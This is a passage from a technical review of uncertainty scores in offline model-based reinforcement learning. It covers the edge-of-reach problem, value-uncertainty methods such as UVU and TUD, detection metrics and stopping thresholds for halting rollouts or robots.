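This is a problem for scores that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose a hopper is in a familiar mid-hop state, but its policy will take it into an unfamiliar lean 20 steps later. If the residual there is 50 and all the others are zero, the value error at the familiar state is $0.99^{20}\times50$, or about 41, even though that state's distance score would be close to zero.

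### Accurate dynamics with wrong values

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most striking evidence that low dynamics error does not guarantee low value error. Sims, Lu and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and left the rest of the training unchanged. Methods such as MOPO and MOBILE penalise uncertainty about the dynamics, so their penalties became zero and they all reduced to the same algorithm. If dynamics error were the main obstacle, this algorithm should have done at least as well as the original methods did with the learned model.

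The table shows returns on D4RL, scaled so that 100 is roughly expert performance. The last column is for RAVL, the method Sims and colleagues propose, which penalises uncertainty about values instead.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned dynamics | Same method, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
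| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With perfect dynamics, the return fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets. Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts that these methods use to stop model errors from accumulating. It happens as follows:

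1. The agent starts each rollout from a recorded state and stops after $k$ steps.
2. Some states lie so far from the recorded ones that no policy can reach them in fewer than $k$ steps. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.
3. Each rollout ends as soon as it reaches such a state, so the agent never tries an action there. The state appears in the training data only as a next state.
4. Training uses the estimated value of the next state as part of the target for the state before it. But it only updates values at states where the agent took an action, so it never corrects the value of an edge-of-reach state.
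5. The policy learns to choose actions with high estimated values, which favours whichever edge-of-reach states the network happens to overestimate.
6. Each update passes the overestimate back to earlier states. The network's estimates rise everywhere, including at the edge, and the next targets are higher still.

Suppose an edge-of-reach state has a true value of 60, but the network outputs 200. If the reward for moving into that state is 1, the target for the previous state is $1+0.99\times200=199$ instead of about 60. The value error is about 139 even though the dynamics error is zero.

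On Walker2d medium-expert, the estimated values grew so large that they would have required rewards of about 100 million per step. The actual rewards stayed below 10, which limits the true discounted return to 1,000. In a toy environment where each action moves the agent across a plane, Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states and changed nothing else. This fixed the problem, although it affected only 0.4 per cent of the states in training.

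Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties have mostly worked by accident, because dynamics uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also more common. In support, they report that these penalties correlate positively with the variance of an ensemble of value networks. Both quantities are uncertainty scores, so the correlation doesn't show how well either tracks true value error.

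A distance score might do better here than a perfect estimate of dynamics error. SUMO's distance, for example, does not become zero when the dynamics model is perfect, because an imagined transition can still be far from every recorded one. Sims and colleagues didn't test this kind of penalty.

To predict value error, it would make more sense for a distance-based score to measure distance to the states where training updates the value network than to the original dataset. The value network trains on imagined states as well as recorded ones, so a state far from the recorded data may still have had thousands of updates if many rollouts pass through it at step 3. A state only slightly farther away may have had none if rollouts reach it only at the last step.

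### Universal value-function uncertainties

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, designed a single-model score that takes later states into account. Their method, UVU, starts with a random network $g$ that never trains, and treats its output as if it were a value function. Working backwards, they calculate the reward that would make it correct:

$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a')$$

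A second network $u$ then learns to predict the value of this artificial reward from the recorded transitions. The score is the squared difference $(u-g)^2$. Because the right answer, $g$, is known everywhere, the score can show where the data were not enough for $u$ to learn it.

If training matches its targets exactly, the difference $e=u-g$ satisfies $e(s,a)=\gamma\,e(s',a')$ on every recorded transition. Suppose the data show an agent walking straight along a corridor, but the policy under evaluation turns off at the third square. The data never include that turn, so $u$ is not trained on it. With $\gamma=0.7$ and a difference of 1 at the turn, the difference is 0.7 one square earlier and 0.49 two squares earlier. The first square therefore gets a high score even though it is in the data. Both networks have a Bellman residual of zero on the recorded transitions, so the residual would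 not reveal the problem.

Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half of the expected squared difference equals the variance of an ensemble of separately trained value networks. This shows that one model can reproduce an ensemble's variance, but it doesn't show that this variance tracks the true value error. The variance in their formula doesn't depend on the observed outcomes, as with a fixed-kernel GP. Two tasks with the same transitions and the same policy therefore get the same scores, even if one has a sudden penalty that the value network can't predict.

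The test of UVU used average return as a proxy for value error. An agent in a grid world had to open a door of a given colour. It learned from a policy that was expert at some combinations of task and layout but always failed at others. Before each episode, the agent could reject the tasks with the highest uncertainty, and it then attempted one of the rest. The table gives the average return on the largest grids.

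| How the agent chose tasks to reject | Average return |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.39 |
| Novelty of the current input | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 value networks | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 6.72 |

UVU did about as well as the largest ensemble. The novelty score did worse than chance, probably because most combinations of task and layout appear somewhere in the data. The agent needed to detect that it would later depart from the recorded behaviour, and the novelty of the starting state doesn't show this.

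The number of networks may also explain part of the pattern. Under the same theory, the variance estimated from three networks has a standard deviation equal to the true variance, so chance often changes which task looks most uncertain. With 35 networks, the standard deviation is about a quarter of the true variance.

These returns don't measure value error. If the agent expects a return of 3 from a task where it would earn 8, the value error is large, but rejecting the task lowers the average return. The agent also compares whole tasks from their starting states, which is easier than ranking the states within an episode. Zanger and colleagues write that ensemble uncertainty correlates well with true estimation errors, but in this experiment they judge both the ensembles and UVU only by return.

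### Deep-kernel and evidential value networks

Charpentier and colleagues compared four ways of adding uncertainty to a value network on three simple control tasks: CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. Two of the methods resemble the single-model scores. The deep-kernel network uses GP variance on learned features. The evidential network fits a normalising flow, which is a density model, to its features and becomes less certain where those features are rare. The other two methods are an ensemble and dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its output varies.

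These scores were evaluated by novelty detection and reward, which are both proxies for value error. The deep-kernel and evidential networks were both very good at recognising pure noise. A more relevant experiment added noise to the CartPole states. As the noise increased, the agents earned less reward and both networks' scores rose.

This suggests that the scores tend to be higher in conditions where the agent does badly. But it compares average scores between environments, so it doesn't show whether the scores rank states within an environment. A low reward also isn't the same as a value error. If an agent expects to earn 20 points in a noisy environment and earns 20, its value estimate is right. Noise in the actions was harder to detect than noise in the states, and none of the four methods has a theoretical guarantee for detecting it.

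Charpentier and colleagues also tracked the scores during training on the original tasks. Only the evidential network's uncertainty fell as the agent gained experience, while the others' rose or didn't settle. These trends don't affect how a finished network ranks its states, but a threshold chosen early in training may not suit the final agent.

### A direct test on cartpole and cheetah

Diaz-Bone and colleagues developed their score for exploration, where an agent seeks out uncertain states instead of stopping at them. Their value network takes an extra input $z$, an index with eight possible settings, and can give a different value estimate for each one. The score is the standard deviation of these estimates:

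$$u(s,a)=\operatorname{Std}_z\big[\hat Q(s,a,z)\big]$$

It measures disagreement between several predictions, as an ensemble score does, but the predictions all come from one trained network, so it lies between single-model and ensemble methods.

The disagreement comes from a fixed random function $g(s,a,z)$ that they add to the network's output. With enough data, the network learns to cancel this function, and the estimates agree. In ordinary temporal-difference (TD) training, where the network learns from its own estimate for the next state, it has to learn the task's values and cancel $g$ at the same time. It effectively trains on the reward

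$$r+\gamma\,g(s',a',z)-g(s,a,z)$$

in which the last two terms are random noise as far as the task is concerned. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore propose an alternative, TUD, that splits the job into three. One part of the network learns values from the real reward, a second part $c$ learns to cancel $g$, and a third passes back whatever remains uncancelled at later states. Once training converges, the estimates for different $z$ differ only by

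$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,(c+g)(s_t,a_t,z)\right]$$

so, as with UVU, a familiar state can have a high score if the policy leads somewhere unfamiliar.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested both kinds of training on two tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and making a simulated cheetah run. For each task, they froze a partly trained policy and trained only the value networks, for two million steps. They repeated this with three random seeds and five length scales for $g$, which control how quickly the random function varies.

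For each task, they chose six anchor configurations that ranged from common to very unusual. The cartpole anchors included a balanced pole and a cart racing along its rail, and one cheetah anchor was upside down. At each anchor they varied one velocity over 20 evenly spaced values, giving 120 states per task. The reference value of each state was the average discounted return over 16 runs of the frozen policy, with a discount factor of 0.99 and up to 2,500 steps per run. They also fitted a kernel density estimate to 30,000 visited states and used it to label the densest third of the 120 states as familiar and the least dense third as unfamiliar.

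On cartpole, TUD's scores had a higher Pearson correlation with absolute value error than those from ordinary TD training at all five length scales. TUD also separated familiar from unfamiliar states better. On the cheetah, it improved both measures only when the length scale was 2.5 or more. Diaz-Bone and colleagues plot the correlations but don't give their values in the text, so the experiment is better evidence that the training method matters than it is for any particular correlation being achievable.

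The cartpole plots suggest why TUD did better. The score was about the same at common and rare states with ordinary training, but TUD made it low at common states while it stayed high at rare ones. Both networks predicted values poorly in parts of the rarely visited regions, so a score that is higher there should correlate somewhat with error.

However, the anchors include extreme cases, so much of the correlation could come from separating ordinary states from bizarre ones. The experiment doesn't include a separate correlation for the familiar third. As in the truck study, each score is also compared with its own network's errors, so TUD's improvement may come partly from having different errors to predict.

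The experiment has no distance score or ordinary ensemble as a baseline. Diaz-Bone and colleagues estimated both the density and the value error at all 120 states, which is enough to test a density score. However, they used the density only to label the states and did not report its correlation with the error.

They did compare their approach with an ensemble on ordinary regression problems, where a network predicts a number that doesn't depend on later states. They used eight real datasets and one artificial problem. The detection column shows how well each score separated familiar points from unfamiliar points with large errors, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The other columns give the Pearson correlation between score and absolute error.

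| Source of the uncertainty score | Detection, real data | Correlation with error, real data | Correlation with error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Random ordinary network as $g$ | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Random smooth function as $g$, length scale 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Random smooth function as $g$, length scale 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

On the real data, the best detector had the lowest correlation with error, and the ensemble had the highest despite being the worst detector. These errors are approximate because they were measured against another network trained on the full dataset. The artificial function was a random draw from a GP with the same type of kernel that the smooth functions imitate, which is close to the ideal case for GP variance. The smooth-function scores lacked this advantage on real data. They also did not depend on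 the observed outcomes, since the network learned to cancel $g$ using only the inputs.

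## Are the measured correlations high enough to decide when to stop?

The best published correlations are probably high enough for filtering imagined data, but too low for halting a running agent at the right moment without many false alarms. A stopping rule has to catch the largest errors while rarely interrupting an agent whose predictions are accurate, and an overall rank correlation doesn't measure this. For example, a score could rank 99 per cent of transitions perfectly but give the lowest scores to the 1 per cent with the largest errors. Its rank correlation with error would be 0.94, yet a stopping rule based on it would miss every dangerous step. Another score could put that 1 per cent at the top and order everything else at random. Its rank correlation would be only 0.03, but a stopping rule with the right threshold would catch every dangerous step without false alarms.

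Real scores fall between these extremes. The estimates here assume, as in the earlier conversions, that score and error are jointly Gaussian after rescaling. At SUMO's average correlation of 0.83, a rule that stops on the highest-scored 10 per cent of transitions would catch about 95 per cent of the transitions with the largest 1 per cent of errors. At 0.63, the correlation for distance on state and action alone, it would catch about 71 per cent. A rule that stops on only the top 1 per cent would catch about 43 per cent at a correlation of 0.83 and about 22 per cent at 0.63.

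### Measures of detection

To measure detection directly, a researcher decides which errors count as bad, such as the largest 1 per cent. For any threshold on the uncertainty score, the detection rate is the share of bad steps that score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good steps that do. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises both rates over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random bad step scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

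Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Average precision sorts the steps from highest score to lowest and averages the precision at each bad step:

$$\text{AP}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{j}{k_j}$$

Here $m$ is the number of bad steps and $k_j$ is the position of the $j$-th one in the list. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of steps that are bad, so average precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare bad steps are. Suppose one of 1,000 steps is bad and ten good steps score higher than it. The AUROC is 0.99, but the average precision is only 1/11, or 0.09, because catching the bad step means accepting ten false alarms.

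Both measures treat an error just above the cut-off the same as an enormous one. The risk-coverage curve keeps the sizes. For a score $u_i$, an error $e_i$ and a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of steps that the agent accepts, and risk is their average error:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_i\mathbf 1[u_i\le\tau],\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\sum_i\mathbf 1[u_i\le\tau]\,e_i}{\sum_i\mathbf 1[u_i\le\tau]}$$

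With a useful score, the risk falls steadily as the agent refuses more of the highest-scored steps.

Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, plot this curve for D4RL data. They use an ensemble of 100 dynamics models to predict which of two policies will earn more over the next 10 to 50 steps, and take the level of agreement among the models as the confidence. On HalfCheetah, 36 to 39 per cent of the predictions are wrong. The area under the curve would equal that error rate if the confidence were random, but it is 0.21 to 0.24, so rejecting low-confidence comparisons reduces the error. However, in most cases no threshold gives a coverage below 50 per cent, probably because all 100 models agree on more than half of the comparisons and a threshold can't separate comparisons with the same confidence. Nearest-neighbour distances rarely tie, so they would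 allow finer control of coverage, though not necessarily a better ranking.

### How well do scores detect the worst errors?

Lu and colleagues measured how well uncertainty scores detected bad steps in the imagined rollouts from their replay test. They defined bad steps first by true dynamics error and then by distance from the training data. The table shows the results for the ensemble variance, averaged over the hopper and HalfCheetah datasets.

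| Steps that count as bad | AUROC, dynamics error | Average precision, dynamics error | AUROC, distance from data | Average precision, distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.16 |

As the definition of a large error gets stricter, AUROC rises because extreme errors stand out more, while average precision falls because there are fewer of them. An average precision of 0.27 is still about 27 times better than guessing. The other three strong ensemble scores have similar AUROCs of 0.92 or 0.93 for the worst 1 per cent of errors, and average precisions of 0.20 to 0.26.

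The ensemble variance is worse at detecting distance from the data, especially at the 10 and 5 per cent levels. Lu and colleagues connect this to feature collapse, but the models may also agree in some distant states because they are accurate there. For a stopping rule, detecting error matters more than detecting distance. A plain distance score detects distance perfectly by definition, but it may detect error less well.

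These figures are all for ensembles. Qiao and colleagues report correlations for SUMO but not AUROC or average precision, so we can only use the Gaussian assumption to estimate roughly how well it detects the worst errors. In the replay test, ensemble variance had rank correlations of 0.60 on HalfCheetah and 0.77 on the hopper. From these, the assumption predicts an average AUROC of 0.93 for the worst 1 per cent of errors, which matches the measured value, and an average precision of about 0.2, somewhat below the measured 0.27. The same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.98 for SUMO and about 0.92 for distance on state and action. Both estimates share the weaknesses of the correlations they are based on, which pool early and late steps.

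*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests single-model scores directly as alarms, but for task failure instead of dynamics error. It compares density, distance and several other scores on robot arms that learned tasks by imitation. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that a score flags and the share of successful runs that it doesn't. The best score in each setting averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. A density score based on a normalising flow did best most often. The distance score, which measures how far an observation's features are from the nearest of 64 cluster centres, was among the top three in only 3 of 16 simulated comparisons. A robot can fail at a task that its model predicts perfectly, so these results don't show how well either score detects dynamics error.

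### False alarms over a whole run

An AUROC of 0.93 sounds high, but it allows many false alarms when bad steps are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of steps are bad, and a rule detects 80 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If the scores of good and bad steps are Gaussian with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. The precision is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.8}{0.01\times0.8+0.99\times0.1}\approx0.07$$

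In a 1,000-step run, the rule catches 8 of the 10 bad steps and raises 99 false alarms. A higher threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more of the bad steps:

| False-alarm rate | Bad steps caught | Precision | False alarms in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 7% | 99 |
| 1% | 42% | 30% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 17% | 63% | 1 |

The last row looks acceptable for filtering imagined data, where a false alarm only discards a good transition. False alarms matter more for a rule that halts the agent at the first alarm. If they are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per step would interrupt 63 per cent of 1,000-step runs that contain no bad steps. Reducing that share to 5 per cent requires a rate of about 0.005 per cent per step, at which the rule detects only 4 per cent of bad steps.

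Real scores change gradually, so false alarms cluster and interrupt fewer runs. If the score changed only once every 20 steps, a 1,000-step run would have 50 chances of a false alarm instead of 1,000. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would then interrupt about 5 per cent of good runs, but the rule would still catch only 17 per cent of bad steps. A run with several separate bad steps gives the rule more chances to catch one, though the first one may already have caused damage.

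### Waiting for several alarms

One remedy is to wait until several steps in a row look bad. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) averages a model's most recent prediction errors so that an isolated spike doesn't raise an alarm. It computes each error after the agent has reached the next state, so it detects mistakes only after they happen. An engineer could average an uncertainty score in the same way.

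Averaging scores over several steps makes lasting faults easier to detect and brief ones harder. In the Gaussian example above, if the scores are independent, a five-step average raises detection from 17 to 95 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, provided all five steps are bad. If only one is bad, detection falls below 2 per cent. The gain is smaller when neighbouring scores are similar, and disappears if they are identical.

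The agent also has to wait longer before it stops. Five steps take 0.04 seconds on the hopper, but 2.5 seconds on a robot that makes two decisions per second. Measuring this delay requires knowing when the failure began. Xu and colleagues measure detection time from the start of the run, so a detector that raises an early alarm by chance can look fast. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) measures it from the onset of the failure. It also counts a successful run as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold even once, which is the right standard for a rule that halts the robot.

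Another remedy is to check each alarm a second time. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), a vision-language model examines each flagged observation to separate harmless anomalies from real failures. In the example with 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, a check that sorted 90 per cent of each kind correctly would leave about 7 correct alarms and 10 false ones, raising precision from 7 to 42 per cent. The check would have to finish before the robot did any damage.

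### Setting the threshold

Even a score that ranks errors well needs a sensible threshold. Qiao and colleagues set SUMO's threshold from the dataset. For each recorded transition, they find the distance $d_i$ to its nearest neighbour among the other transitions, and stop an imagined rollout when the score exceeds

$$\epsilon=\alpha\,\max_i\,\log(d_i+1)$$

They use $\alpha=5$, after comparing 1, 5 and 10 on one HalfCheetah dataset. Because $\alpha$ multiplies a logarithm, the rollout stops at a distance of $(d_{\max}+1)^{\alpha}-1$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest $d_i$. If $d_{\max}$ is 1, this limit is 31, whereas multiplying the distance itself by $\alpha$ would give 5. If $d_{\max}$ is 1.5, the limit is about 97. Two hopper transitions can differ by only about 70 if their velocities stay within the recorded limits, so the rule would then stop a rollout only after the model had predicted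 impossible values. A single isolated transition in the dataset could cause this, because the limit depends on the maximum.

A quantile is less sensitive to one unusual transition. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, stop a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of its values on the dataset. They varied this quantile without changing the score or the rest of the method:

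| Quantile used as threshold | Average return on 12 D4RL datasets |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (the maximum) | 80.1 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 |

If the stopping threshold were set at the 0.9 quantile, a tenth of the recorded transitions would trigger a stop. A rollout through familiar states would then last about ten steps, assuming each step triggered a stop independently. Ni and colleagues found that short rollouts led the agent to overestimate values, because the training target then relies heavily on the value network's estimate for the final state. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 200. This resembles the edge-of-reach problem, in which value errors grow even though the dynamics are correct. Their method has no penalty for unfamiliar states, so early stopping may do less harm in methods that have one.

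*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets the threshold from the model's forecasts. Near the end of a warm-up period, the method records the typical uncertainty at a chosen forecast step, and it later stops any rollout that reaches this level. If the chosen step is 20, a rollout stops once it is as uncertain as a typical forecast 20 steps ahead was near the end of the warm-up.

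None of these thresholds depends on the size of the model's errors. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) attributes the failure to confidence that doesn't match how often or how badly a model is wrong, especially where data are sparse. An engineer could instead set the threshold from measured errors, by plotting the risk-coverage curve on held-out transitions and choosing the highest threshold that keeps the average error tolerable. This works only if the held-out transitions resemble those the agent will encounter.

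Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate for whole runs. The surgical robot study records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest as its threshold. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has at most a 1 in 20 (5 per cent) chance of exceeding the threshold. The threshold in *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* is much less strict. It is the 95th percentile of held-out averages, so 5 per cent of individual averages exceed it even under normal conditions.

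The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With only 19 runs, the threshold can be too low by chance, and there is about a 14 per cent chance that the actual rate is above 10 per cent. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. Even a random score would satisfy it, because the proof doesn't depend on a link between score and error.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the conformal threshold over time, based on the average and usual spread of successful runs' scores at each step. This suits scores that normally rise during a run, since a fixed threshold would raise too few alarms early and too many late. Like other conformal methods, the method assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the paper acknowledges that unseen tasks aren't available for calibration.

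Xu and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by giving real robots unfamiliar starting conditions, such as a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it. With thresholds from the familiar conditions, most scores produced many more false alarms, and at times flagged nearly every successful run. Thresholds calibrated on successful runs under the new conditions worked better, but an engineer would have to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues note that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified. In simulation, where they moved a camera by 10 centimetres during the run, the original thresholds still worked well.

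A shift can also increase missed errors. The ensemble scores ranked HalfCheetah errors less accurately when policies exploited the model, so a threshold that catches most bad steps in recorded data may catch fewer once an agent has trained inside the model.

### Do higher returns show that stopping works?

Qiao and colleagues tested SUMO's stopping rule in AMOReL, their adaptation of the MOReL algorithm. Replacing AMOReL's ensemble score with SUMO raised the average return from 72.2 to 80.3, with gains on 10 of the 15 datasets. This suggests that distance can be useful for deciding when to end a rollout, but it is weak evidence that SUMO ranks errors well. On Walker2d expert, SUMO ranked errors much better than max pairwise difference, the score MOReL uses, yet AMOReL's return was slightly lower with SUMO (106.3 compared with 107.2).

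If better ranking caused the higher returns, the datasets where SUMO improved the rank correlation most should also tend to show the largest gains in return. The rank correlation between the two improvements, calculated from the published tables for the 15 datasets, is 0.66 with AMOReL. It is only −0.04 with the original MOReL and −0.12 with MOPO, which uses max aleatoric and penalises uncertain steps instead of stopping. The apparent link in AMOReL may therefore be a coincidence or specific to that algorithm.

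A new score also changes how often rollouts stop, and Ni and colleagues show that the threshold alone can greatly change returns. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that both scores stop the same share of steps.

### Stopping or continuing after an alarm

Lu and colleagues argue that penalising an uncertain step may be better than ending the rollout there. Since imagined rollouts can recover from a spike in error, stopping at the spike throws away the accurate transitions that follow. The agent can still learn from those transitions, even though a wrong prediction led to them, because it learns from each one separately. When Lu and colleagues tuned MOPO's settings for each dataset, the best rollout length was 37 steps or more on 6 of 12 datasets, compared with at most 5 in the original method.

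This argument doesn't apply to a physical robot. An imagined hopper can return to a normal pose after an impossible prediction, but a real one that has fallen stays down. When harm is irreversible, there is good reason to stop early and accept more false alarms. With a precision of 7 per cent, stopping at an average alarm is worthwhile if a bad step is more than about 13 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. A robot spilling some water may not do that much harm, but a heavy truck on ice easily could. The calculation assumes that every bad step causes harm. If only one in a hundred does, that harm would have to be about 1,300 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

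Stopping also has to be safe. A robot arm can usually hold still, but a drone in flight has to land, and a truck on a motorway has to brake and pull over. The robot would have to do this in a state where its model may be wrong. An earlier alarm leaves it closer to familiar conditions but requires a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. A milder response, such as slowing down or asking a person for help, would make each false alarm less disruptive and a lower threshold more practical.
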